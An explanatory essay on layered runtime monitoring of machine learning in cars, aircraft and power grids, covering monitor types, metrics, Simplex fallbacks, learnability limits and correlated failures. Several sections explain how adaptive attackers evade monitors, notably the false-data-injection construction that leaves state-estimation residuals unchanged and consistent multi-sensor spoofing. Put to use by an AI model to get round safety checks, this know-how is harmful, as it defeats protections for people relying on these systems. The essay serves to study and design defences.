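# Layered runtime monitoring of machine learning systems: inputs, internal activations, outputs and timing

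## What runtime monitors watch and what they do after an alarm

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a machine learning system while it works and accepts or rejects what it is doing. Engineers add one where a mistake could injure somebody, as in self-driving cars, landing aids for aircraft or surgical robots. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give four reasons why testing before release cannot settle whether such systems are safe: a learned model has no full specification, its predictions are hard to trace, no test can cover every possible image, and neural networks can be wrong with high confidence. A monitor flags the moments when nobody should trust the model, so that another part of the system can act, but it does not improve the model itself.

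### One frame from sensor to decision

A self-driving car may carry both a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances by timing the return of laser pulses. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* that cars carry both because a camera image shows colour, texture and road signs but no depth, while a LiDAR scan, a three-dimensional cloud of points, gives exact positions and shapes but little texture. Software fuses the image and the scan into one account of the scene.

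*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes how camera and LiDAR data are processed in a self-driving car. The camera typically captures 30 to 60 images a second and the LiDAR 10 to 20 scans. Each sensor timestamps its measurements using its own clock and sends them over the car's network to a computer, which keeps the latest messages from each sensor in a queue. Because the sensors do not measure at the same moment, the computer matches each image with the scan that has the nearest timestamp, and accepts the pair if the two timestamps differ by no more than a fixed tolerance. Separate neural networks turn the image and the scan into numerical features, a fusion step merges the features, and a final stage lists the objects detected, such as a car 30 metres ahead. Planning software uses this list to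 determine whether to brake.

A monitor can check a model's inputs, internal activations, outputs or timing. An input monitor examines the image or scan before the model processes it. A simple one measures the brightness of every training image, records the usual range, and rejects any new image outside it. An internal monitor reads activations, the numbers that the network's intermediate layers compute. It might store the lowest and highest value of each neuron in one layer over the training images that the model got right, and raise an alarm when a neuron's value for a new image falls outside those limits.

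An output monitor checks the model's answers. A pedestrian should not appear in one frame, vanish in the next and return in the one after, so the monitor can raise an alarm when this happens. A timing monitor checks when data arrive and when computations finish. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) presents a control system built around a neural network, in which the monitor checks for a fresh message from the network. A stale message means that the network's side of the system has missed a deadline. Such delays are common because the software and chips that run neural networks are designed for average speed rather than worst-case speed.

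The European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes three targets for monitoring: the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). Timing is also worth monitoring because, as Shahriar and colleagues point out, scans and images are paired by their timestamps, without checking their content. If a scan has the wrong timestamp, the computer will fuse it with an image from a different moment whose timestamp matches.

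Some monitors compare one source with another. A cross-modal check, for example, tests whether the camera and the LiDAR agree about the same scene. Ferreira and colleagues consider such comparisons powerful for geometric questions, such as where an object is, but of little use for purely semantic ones, such as what kind of object it is. Engineers can also combine several monitors on different surfaces, which is called layered monitoring. The benefit depends on the monitors failing on different frames, so it is lost in a common-cause failure, where one cause defeats several monitors at once. To reduce that risk, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, recommend building redundant components with different training data, kinds of model or sensors, but they find it challenging to estimate how far such differences prevent common-cause failures.

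### Unusual inputs, wrong answers and false inputs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three threats that each need a different kind of monitor.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. If they designed a car for clear daylight, a camera frame taken at night violates the ODD, even if the model handles it well. Simple rules can catch such violations, often using a clock, a position sensor or a weather report, because the image alone may not reveal the conditions. Engineers can verify these rules, which is a large advantage in certification.

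An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs markedly from the training data. An overturned truck in full daylight is inside a car's operational design domain (ODD), but it is OOD if no training image showed one. Dario and colleagues apply the term only to inputs inside the ODD, to keep OOD inputs separate from inputs outside the ODD. They propose that OOD monitors use only inputs and data about those inputs. A strange activation could come from a strange image or from a model that misreads an ordinary one, and the monitor could not distinguish the two.

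The remaining threat is an error on in-distribution data. For example, a model may miss a pedestrian in plain view in a frame that closely resembles its training data. An input monitor has no basis for rejecting this frame, so detecting the error requires monitors that check the model's activations or outputs.

Behind the third category lies an idea from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

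D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

Here f(x) is the model's answer to the input x and Ω(x) is the correct answer. Any input outside this set is out-of-model-scope (OMS). The set depends on the model, so retraining the network changes it. OMS is different from OOD, since a model may recognise the overturned truck although it has never seen one, and it may fail on an ordinary street. Guérin and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is only a proxy for the real goal of discarding wrong answers. They add that the proxy is vague, because gradually brightening a photograph lowers the model's accuracy gradually, with no clear point at which the picture stops being in-distribution.

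That seems right as a standard for judging monitors. It does not make the monitor's task any easier, because Ω(x) is available only in tests, where people have labelled the data. (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses "out-of-model-scope" more narrowly, for inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the model's answer depends.)

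Spoofed inputs, which an attacker has fabricated or altered to mislead the system about the world, fit this scheme badly. Suppose the car is on an empty road and an attacker feeds it a LiDAR scan of a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead. The afternoon is clear and the road is ordinary, so the conditions satisfy the ODD. The scan looks like thousands of training scans, so it is in-distribution. The model reports a stationary vehicle, which is a correct reading of the scan.

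Dario and colleagues list adversarial attacks as a source of in-distribution errors. This fits an attack that changes a true image too slightly for people to notice but causes the model to make an error. In the spoofing case, however, the model processes the forged scan correctly, but the scan misrepresents the road. Whether the scan is OMS depends on whether the right answer is defined by the content of the scan or the state of the road. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) simplify their notation by assuming that the sensor input is representative of the state of the world. This assumption usually hides the question, and spoofing violates it. A monitor that examines only the scan has nothing to compare it with, so it needs other evidence, such as the camera, the timing of the message, or earlier frames in which a real vehicle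 would already have been visible.

### Accidents, spoofing and adaptive attack

Tian and colleagues describe accidental faults in vehicle sensors. A stone can crack the camera lens, a bump can shift the LiDAR on its mounting, raindrops can blur the image, and an oncoming car's high beam can overwhelm the LiDAR's detectors. Because these faults are accidental, engineers can list them, estimate how often they occur and test how the system handles them. An input monitor can detect many of them, but a slightly shifted LiDAR is harder to catch because its scans may look normal even though every position in them is wrong.

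Spoofing attacks deliberately give the system a false picture of its surroundings. Ferreira and colleagues mention black lines painted on a road so that the model mistakes them for a lane. An attack can also come through the car's network. Shahriar and colleagues describe a hijacked control unit that sends genuine LiDAR data with a forged timestamp. A second sensor does not guarantee safety, because attackers can mislead the camera and the LiDAR together.

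An adaptive attacker shapes the input to satisfy a known monitor. If the monitor rejects images outside a certain range of brightness, the attacker stays inside the range. If the pairing step tolerates a gap of a few milliseconds between timestamps, the attacker forges a timestamp within that gap. A 95 percent detection rate on randomly chosen faults is therefore a poor guide to how well the monitor will catch an attacker, who can look for the other 5 percent and use only those.

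### Scores, thresholds and a table of 100 frames

Most monitors compute a score, with higher values for more suspicious frames, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold that engineers have chosen. Imagine that the car processes 100 frames and that its object detector is wrong on 20 of them. (For a detector, Dario and colleagues treat a whole frame as wrong if the model misses one object or invents one.) At some threshold the monitor produces these results:

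| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Model right | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 31 | 69 | 100 |

The true positive rate is the share of bad frames that raise an alarm, 15/20 or 75 percent. The false positive rate is the share of good frames that raise one, 16/80 or 20 percent. Guerin and colleagues introduced three other measures, which in their simplest form are shares of all 100 frames. Safety gain is the share where the monitor catches an error (0.15), residual hazard the share where it misses one (0.05), and availability cost the share where it rejects a correct result (0.16). Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's own error rate, 0.20, so increasing safety gain reduces residual hazard by the same amount.

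The two sets of measures can give quite different impressions of the same monitor. The monitor in the table catches three quarters of the errors and rejects only a fifth of the correct results, yet more than half of its alarms are false. If the model improves until it errs on 2 frames in 100 and both of the monitor's rates stay the same, the monitor will catch an average of 1.5 errors per 100 frames and reject almost 20 correct results. Over nine in ten alarms will then be false.

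Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more good frames. To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random bad frame as more suspicious than a random good one. The table gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one bad and one good frame. An AUROC of 0.85 means that the monitor ranks 1,360 of those pairs correctly, if no scores tie. Guessing would rank about 800 correctly, an AUROC of 0.5. A car in use runs at one threshold, however, and the AUROC does not measure how many false alarms occur at that threshold.

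All of these figures depend on what the tester counts as bad. Guerin and colleagues show that a tester may count either the model's errors or the frames with some listed threat, such as altered lighting, and that the same monitor can look better or worse depending on the choice. The table also gives every error the same weight, though missing a pedestrian on the pavement matters less than missing one directly in front of the car. In its general form, safety gain is how much the monitor changes the expected safety of everything that follows a prediction. In this form it can be negative. For example, when a drone has to make an emergency landing, a monitor that rejects a good landing site may leave only worse ones.

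### After the alarm

The mildest response is to discard the result. The car drops one frame and plans with the previous list of objects until the next frame arrives. At 20 metres per second and ten frames a second, it travels two metres in that time, which is usually tolerable once but dangerous if the alarms continue. Ferreira and colleagues also describe repairs. Software can remove haze from an image, a backup sensor can take over, or the system can give a more general answer, such as "vehicle" when it cannot distinguish a car from a truck.

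If the problem persists, another component has to take control. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, whose principle Lui Sha explains with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Sha imagines a slow sorting program that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The system lets the fast program reorder the list but not add, change or delete items. It also starts a timer and checks whether the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the fast program runs out of time or returns a list that is out of order, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is always correct however bad the fast program is.

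Steering commands are harder to check than sorted lists because often nobody can tell whether a command is the correct one. Sha therefore has the monitor check only whether the simple controller could still keep the system stable after the command. The monitor rejects the command if the simple controller might not be able to, and otherwise allows it, even if it is incorrect.

Nesti and colleagues apply the idea to a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. A monitor switches between a neural controller without guarantees and a simple safe controller. It computes an index xᵀPx, where x is a vector of the pendulum's angles and speeds and P is a matrix fitted in advance. The index is 0 at the point of balance and 1 at the edge of a region from which the safe controller can recover. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1, and the neural controller regains control only when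 the index has dropped below 0.1. The gap between the two limits prevents rapid switching. Strictly, the monitor should test the predicted next state, since one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the region between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but leave the prediction out because computing time is limited and their region is a cautious estimate.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design the simple controller keeps control permanently after a switch, and proposes a version that hands control back.

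The simple fallback controller only has to keep or restore safety, not do the advanced controller's job, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as the basis of the design. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, as a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The Boeing 777 has a more capable fallback. Sha reports that its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, and that the modern controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

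Falling back on a simple safe controller is harder in cars with cameras. A pendulum's angle comes directly from a position sensor, but a car may need a neural network just to locate pedestrians, and Ferreira and colleagues observe that simple controllers without one are hard to design. Spoofing makes this worse because it can create a common-cause failure within the safety mechanism. If the monitor and the safe controller both take their distances from the LiDAR, a forged scan gives both false distances, and switching to the safe controller provides no protection.

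In many designs, the only remaining fallback is a human driver or an emergency stop. Ferreira and colleagues argue that handing over to a person is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that braking hard may be unsafe on a motorway. If the alarm triggers an emergency stop, an attacker who can set it off at will can also stop the car. How many false alarms a system can tolerate therefore depends on its fallback. The table above covers ten seconds of driving at ten frames a second. Sixteen dropped frames in that time might pass unnoticed if they were scattered, but the same monitor could not be used to trigger the brakes directly.

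## What mathematics says about monitoring one surface and about adding more

Engineers can set a monitor's threshold to trade missed errors against false alarms, but the data that reach the monitor limit how far it can reduce both. Probability theory gives this limit as a single number, which applies to every possible monitor on a given surface.

### The ceiling on a single monitor

Suppose a monitor classifies each LiDAR scan as sparse, ordinary or dense by its number of points. In normal driving, 10 percent of scans are sparse, 80 percent ordinary and 10 percent dense. Under a spoofing attack, the shares are 20, 70 and 10 percent. If the monitor raises an alarm only on sparse scans, its true positive rate is 20 percent and its false positive rate is 10 percent. If it also raises an alarm on dense scans, the rates rise to 30 and 20 percent. The true positive rate exceeds the false positive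 rate by ten percentage points in both cases, and no other choice of classes gives a larger difference.

In general, let P be the probability distribution of the monitor's data in normal operation and Q the distribution during spoofing. Every monitor amounts to a set A of data that trigger an alarm, so its true positive rate is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A). The total variation distance V is the largest difference between Q(A) and P(A) that any set A can produce. It follows directly that

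true positive rate − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ V

In the example, V is 0.10. The bound also covers monitors that decide partly at random, because their rates are averages over several sets. It limits the AUROC to 0.5 + V − V²/2, which is 0.595 here.

If a spoof leaves the distribution unchanged, V is zero and the two rates are equal. The monitor then catches forged scans only as often as it rejects genuine ones. Against a monitor that checks one scan at a time, an attacker can achieve this by replaying genuine scans in random order. (A monitor that also stores the previous scan has a different P and Q, over pairs of scans, and could detect that the scene jumps.)

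Most attackers want the scan to show something specific, such as a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead. Perhaps one normal scan in 500 shows this, whereas every forged scan does, so V is close to 1. A monitor that rejected every scan showing a close stationary vehicle would catch the attack, but it would also reject scans of real vehicles in that position, which is the worst time for a false alarm. The useful comparison is between forged and genuine scans that show the same scene. A good forgery makes V small in that comparison, even when V across all scans is large.

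Adding a second surface can raise V from zero. Suppose that half of all frames in heavy traffic contain a vehicle directly ahead, and that the camera and the LiDAR always agree about whether one is there. An attacker then replays old LiDAR scans at random. Each sensor still reports a vehicle in half of the frames, so V is zero for a monitor on either sensor alone. But the two sensors now disagree in half of the frames, so an alarm on disagreement catches 50 percent of the forged scans with no false alarms. Extra data can never lower V, since a monitor can ignore them, but they may not raise it if the attacker also controls the second sensor and keeps the two consistent.

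### False readings that agree with each other

Researchers on electric power grids worked out an exact version of this problem. A control centre cannot measure everything about a grid, so it estimates the grid's state from more meter readings than it strictly needs and uses the surplus to find faulty meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, write the relation as

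z = Hx + e

Here x holds the n unknown state variables, z the m meter readings and e the measurement noise. The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, and is determined by the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. The control centre computes the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. It then computes the residual z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate does not explain, and raises an alarm if the length of this vector exceeds a threshold τ. If the meter errors follow a normal distribution, the squared length, suitably scaled, follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Engineers can therefore set τ to give the false alarm rate they are willing to accept.

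Now let an attacker add false data a to the readings, with a = Hc for some vector c. These are exactly the changes that the meters would have shown if the true state had moved by c. The best fit moves with them, from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack does not change the residual, so it does not trigger the alarm. By choosing c, the attacker can make the error in the estimate as large as they like.

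For example, suppose a vehicle has three equally accurate sensors that all measure its position. H is then a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of the readings. The table shows what happens, ignoring noise, when an attacker shifts some of the readings by 3 metres.

| Shift of each sensor | Shift of the estimate | Residuals | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 2.45 |
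| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.25 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, −2.25 | 2.60 |

Shifting one sensor's reading leaves a clear trace, but shifting all three leaves none, even though the position error is three times as large. A fourth sensor that the attacker cannot reach restores detection but does not show which readings are false. The largest residual belongs to the fourth sensor, the only correct one. Liu and colleagues describe an older routine that discards the reading with the largest residual and repeats the test. Here it would discard the fourth sensor's reading and accept the false position, because the other three agree perfectly. An alarm of this kind should therefore trigger a fallback that does not depend on identifying the altered sensors.

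Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls any set of more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n the number of state variables, can introduce an error without being detected. An attacker therefore needs all the sensors when three or four measure a single position. In a power grid, a well-chosen set can be far smaller because each state variable affects only a few nearby meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to plant a chosen error in one state variable needed only 10 meters in most cases, compared with roughly 800 under the general guarantee. When any error would do, a search on an ordinary PC found a set of at most four meters in about a tenth of a second.

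The attack is hard to carry out. The attacker must know H, which normally only the control centre has and which changes whenever engineers take equipment out of service. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The equation is also a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice something odd. But the forgery need not be perfect, because the test has to tolerate the small residuals that noise in genuine meters produces. Liu and colleagues show how an attacker can use this tolerance to add further error.

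The theorem does not apply directly to cars, because no matrix links the pixels of a camera to the points of a LiDAR scan, but the reasoning behind it still holds. An attacker who can work out what every sensor would record in one consistent false world, and can feed each sensor that data, will pass any check that compares the sensors. Satellite navigation spoofers do this when they forge all of a receiver's signals together, and delaying the camera and the LiDAR by the same amount has a similar effect. The strength of a consistency check is therefore limited by how hard it is for an attacker to reach the least accessible sensor. When engineers choose an extra sensor, its accuracy may matter less than how hard it is to reach.

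### What activations and outputs can add

A layered design may include monitors on a network's activations and outputs. For spoofed inputs there is a strict limit on what these can contribute, called the data-processing inequality. Let T be the fact of whether an input is genuine, X the input, A the activations that the network computes from X, and Y the output that it computes from A. If I(T; X) is the amount of information that X carries about T, then

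I(T; Y) ≤ I(T; A) ≤ I(T; X)

For alarms, V for the activations cannot exceed V for the inputs. If an internal monitor raises an alarm when the activations fall in some set B, an input monitor can raise exactly the same alarms by rejecting every input whose activations fall in B. It therefore achieves the same rates. If the attacker has made forged scans indistinguishable from genuine ones, their activations are indistinguishable as well.

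Processing can also destroy evidence. Forged scans might have measurement noise that is slightly too regular. This noise doesn't help a network find vehicles, so a network trained for that task may compute the same activations for a forged scan and a genuine one. If it does, a monitor on the activations cannot detect the forgery, even though a monitor on the raw scan could have.

Internal monitors can still catch a model's errors on ordinary inputs, because the inequality concerns only whether the input is true. The activations depend on the model's weights, which an input monitor usually has no information about. Activations can also reveal a memory fault in the computer, because they then no longer follow from the input alone.

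Activations can also make a test easier to find. The inequality compares the best possible monitors, with no limit on computing time or training data. A condition as simple as "this neuron exceeds 4" may correspond to a condition on two million pixels that is too complicated to write down or learn directly. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that unusual inputs are often clearly separate from ordinary ones in the internal representation of a suitably trained network. An internal monitor can therefore outperform every input monitor that engineers have built.

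The inequality does not apply to a monitor that uses information other than the current input. For example, a check on whether pedestrians vanish between frames also uses earlier inputs. The image in a message does not determine when the message arrives, so a timing monitor may provide evidence that no image monitor could extract.

### When a detector can learn what is unusual

The bound above assumes that P and Q are known. Engineers who build an OOD detector have training data sampled from P but nothing from Q. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is enough. They call OOD detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough ordinary examples, comes arbitrarily close to the lowest error rate that its type of detector allows. The algorithm must do this at a common rate for every combination of ordinary and unusual data that might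 occur.

With no restriction on what data might occur, no non-trivial class of detectors can be guaranteed to learn from ordinary data alone how to get close to the lowest possible error rate. Overlap between ordinary and unusual data is enough to cause failure. Suppose that half of the ordinary scans are of kind a and half of kind b, while half of the unusual scans are of kind b and half of kind c. Any sensible detector accepts a and rejects c. The right choice for b depends on α, the share of scans in use that are unusual. Accepting b gives an error rate of α/2, and rejecting it gives (1 − α)/2. The training data contain equal numbers of a and b whatever α is, so the detector cannot learn from them which choice is better. If it accepts b and α turns out to be 0.9, it errs on 45 percent of scans, when rejecting b would have reduced this to 5 percent.

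Fang and colleagues express the same point geometrically. Plotted against α, a fixed detector's error rate is a straight line, but the lowest possible error rate in the example rises until α is one half and then falls. Their necessary condition for learnability is that the lowest possible error rate is also a straight line. A spoofed scan that resembles ordinary data is of kind b, so the theory does not guarantee that a detector can learn to catch it.

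Detection can be unlearnable even when the two kinds of data never overlap, because a finite training sample leaves gaps. An input in a gap may be unusual, or it may be an ordinary one that the sample missed. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable in this setting for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs. Neural networks of a fixed size normally meet both conditions. For these networks and data that never overlap, detection becomes learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. A digital camera meets the finiteness condition, but it can produce so many different images that this gives no practical assurance.

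Detection is learnable under further assumptions. One is that unusual inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from ordinary ones, as photographs of textures do from images of handwritten digits; this result also requires suitable technical conditions. Another is that the ordinary data come from one of finitely many known distributions and, for each of these, a single detector does nearly as well as possible on the ordinary data and on all the unusual data that may accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility theorems for AUROC, so reporting AUROC instead of an error rate does not avoid the difficulty.

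Garov and Chaudhuri reach more optimistic results, partly because they relax the 2022 definition by letting the number of examples needed vary from one distribution to another, rather than setting a single limit for all. They prove that detection can still be impossible when ordinary and unusual data do not overlap. It becomes possible if the two are also a fixed distance τ apart. A simple algorithm then works, which accepts an input if it lies within τ of some training example and rejects it otherwise. Detection is also possible without this gap if one of the two distributions has a sufficiently smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have such properties.

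That is plausible for accidents, because nothing makes a cracked lens produce images close to the training data. An attacker, however, can deliberately keep every forged input within τ of a genuine one. Good benchmark results are therefore evidence that an OOD detector can catch odd weather and strange objects, but little evidence that it can catch spoofing.

### Stacking alarms

The obvious way to combine monitors is to raise an alarm whenever any of them does. If three monitors each miss 20 percent of spoofs and their misses are independent, all three miss a given spoof with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

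Suppose instead that 5 percent of spoofs defeat all three, perhaps because these spoofs are consistent across every sensor the monitors use. Each monitor still misses 20 percent overall, so it must miss about 15.8 percent of the remaining spoofs. If those misses are independent, the joint miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054

or about 5.4 percent, nearly seven times the earlier figure. Tests of each monitor on its own would not reveal the difference, since each scores 80 percent in both cases. A fourth monitor with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 5.1 percent. Without any assumption about dependence, three individual miss rates of 20 percent are compatible with a joint rate anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. Against an adaptive attacker who discovers the 5 percent, it is 100 percent.

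False alarms also accumulate. If each of three monitors wrongly rejects 1 percent of good frames, independently of the others, together they reject 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent. A system that processes 10 frames a second handles 36,000 an hour, so the total rises from 360 false alarms an hour with one monitor to roughly 1,070 with three. Dependence helps here, because the total stays at 360 if all three monitors wrongly reject the same frames. Real false alarms also tend to come in bursts, for instance while a car leaves a dark tunnel, so there are fewer separate interruptions than rejected frames.

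If the system reacts only when at least two of the three monitors raise an alarm, independent false alarms fall sharply, to about 11 an hour, but the joint miss rate rises from 0.8 to 10.4 percent. Engineers can instead keep the "any alarm" rule and tighten each monitor's threshold until its false positive rate is a third of a percent. This brings the combined false positive rate back to 1 percent, but every monitor misses more spoofs than before.

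### Combining scores

An alarm reduces a monitor's score to yes or no and throws the rest away. Two scores just below their thresholds count for nothing, although together they may be strong evidence. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, identifies the best way to use them. Let s be the list of all the monitors' scores, p(s) its probability density in normal operation and q(s) its density during spoofing. The best rule raises an alarm when

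q(s) / p(s) > k

where k sets the false positive rate. No other rule with the same false positive rate catches more spoofs. The reason is a matter of exchange. To change the rule without changing the false positive rate, one has to give up some alarms where the ratio is above k and add others where it is at most k, and each such trade loses at least as many true alarms as it gains. With k = 1, the rule reaches the bound V.

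If the monitors' scores are independent both in normal operation and during spoofing, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. Each monitor then contributes according to the strength of the evidence its score provides for or against spoofing. Suppose two such monitors have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for genuine frames and 2 for spoofed ones. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, one monitor alone catches 37 percent of spoofs. Raising an alarm when either score is high catches 49 percent, with both thresholds raised to keep the total false positive rate at 1 percent. Adding the same two scores and setting a threshold on the sum catches 69 percent at that rate.

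These gains depend on knowing q, and no sample of future attacks exists. Engineers can fit the rule to recorded attacks, but it is then the best rule only for those attacks. Adding scores that are not independent also counts the same evidence twice. If both monitors react to rain, for example, rain can push the sum over the threshold without any attack. An attacker who knows how the system combines scores can also concentrate on the score that is easiest to lower.

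### Why separately built checks fail together

Software engineers argued about whether programs fail independently long before anyone monitored neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method promises high reliability if the programs fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a test of that assumption.

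Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program decides whether radar reflections come from a threat. The students worked from one carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed its own set of 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

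Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, but this happened on 1,255. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities had the same faults, so shared teaching does not explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

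Knight and Leveson studied one small program and concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than the independence assumption predicts, not that the method is useless. Supporters of the method objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some had described the work inaccurately. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again trying out many versions of one program, now that language models can write them cheaply.

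Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how programs written independently can fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others, so if one program has failed, the input is probably a hard one and the next program is more likely to fail too. In a model that they take from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller, the probability that channels A and B both fail is

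p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the average failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities on a particular input. The covariance is positive if both channels find the same inputs hard.

The same model applies to monitors. Suppose that a quarter of all frames show rain, and that two monitors each miss 65 percent of spoofs in rain and 5 percent otherwise, or 20 percent on average. Independence would give a joint miss rate of 4 percent, but the actual rate is 10.75 percent even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather. If the second monitor instead misses 5 percent of spoofs in rain and 25 percent otherwise, its average is still 20 percent, but the joint rate falls to 1.75 percent, better than independence. This is the best argument for placing monitors on different surfaces, but different surfaces don't guarantee different weaknesses.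 An input monitor and an internal monitor tuned on the same sunny images may both be weak in rain.

Testing can expose a large covariance, as Knight and Leveson did with a million cases, but it cannot rule out a small one when the required reliability is extremely high. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. For functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, the target is about one failure in a billion hours, and a single test system would take more than 100,000 years to run that long.

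### A second channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by considering whether the second channel has any serious faults, rather than how often it fails. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is "possibly perfect", meaning it is so simple that it may contain no serious fault, in which case it never fails. Let p_A be the probability that A fails when the system needs it, and let p_B now be the probability that B is imperfect.

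The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B has a fault is a fixed fact about its design, and knowing it tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular occasion. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

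P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Hard inputs no longer cause trouble, because "B is imperfect" does not refer to any particular input. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its failure probability had to be no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. If assessors gave it a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound on the pair's failure probability would be 1 in 100,000.

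That calculation leaves out faults that the channels share, such as a misunderstanding about what the system should do. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these, making the total C + p_A × p_B, and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. With the numbers above, the total doubles to 2 in 100,000. Simplifying B further or checking it more thoroughly cannot bring the total below C.

The argument also applies to a monitor watching an operational channel. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × P, where F is the failure rate of the channel, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from parts that the channel and monitor share, such as sensors. Even a modest P of 1 in 1,000 makes the second term a thousandth of F. False alarms need a separate analysis. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor may have to meet a far stricter standard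 for them, around 1 in a million, if a false alarm is dangerous and there is no other evidence that false alarms are rare.

In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor that checked whether the flight data were physically plausible treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument screens temporarily went blank during the recovery. The monitor had worked as specified, but its designers had not imagined this event. Any monitor that rejects unusual inputs has this weakness.

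One monitor can also block another's warning. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. An independent component measured low fuel and generated a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They recommend that monitors check safety properties of the whole system, such as how fuel is distributed among the tanks, because the requirements for individual components may be wrong.

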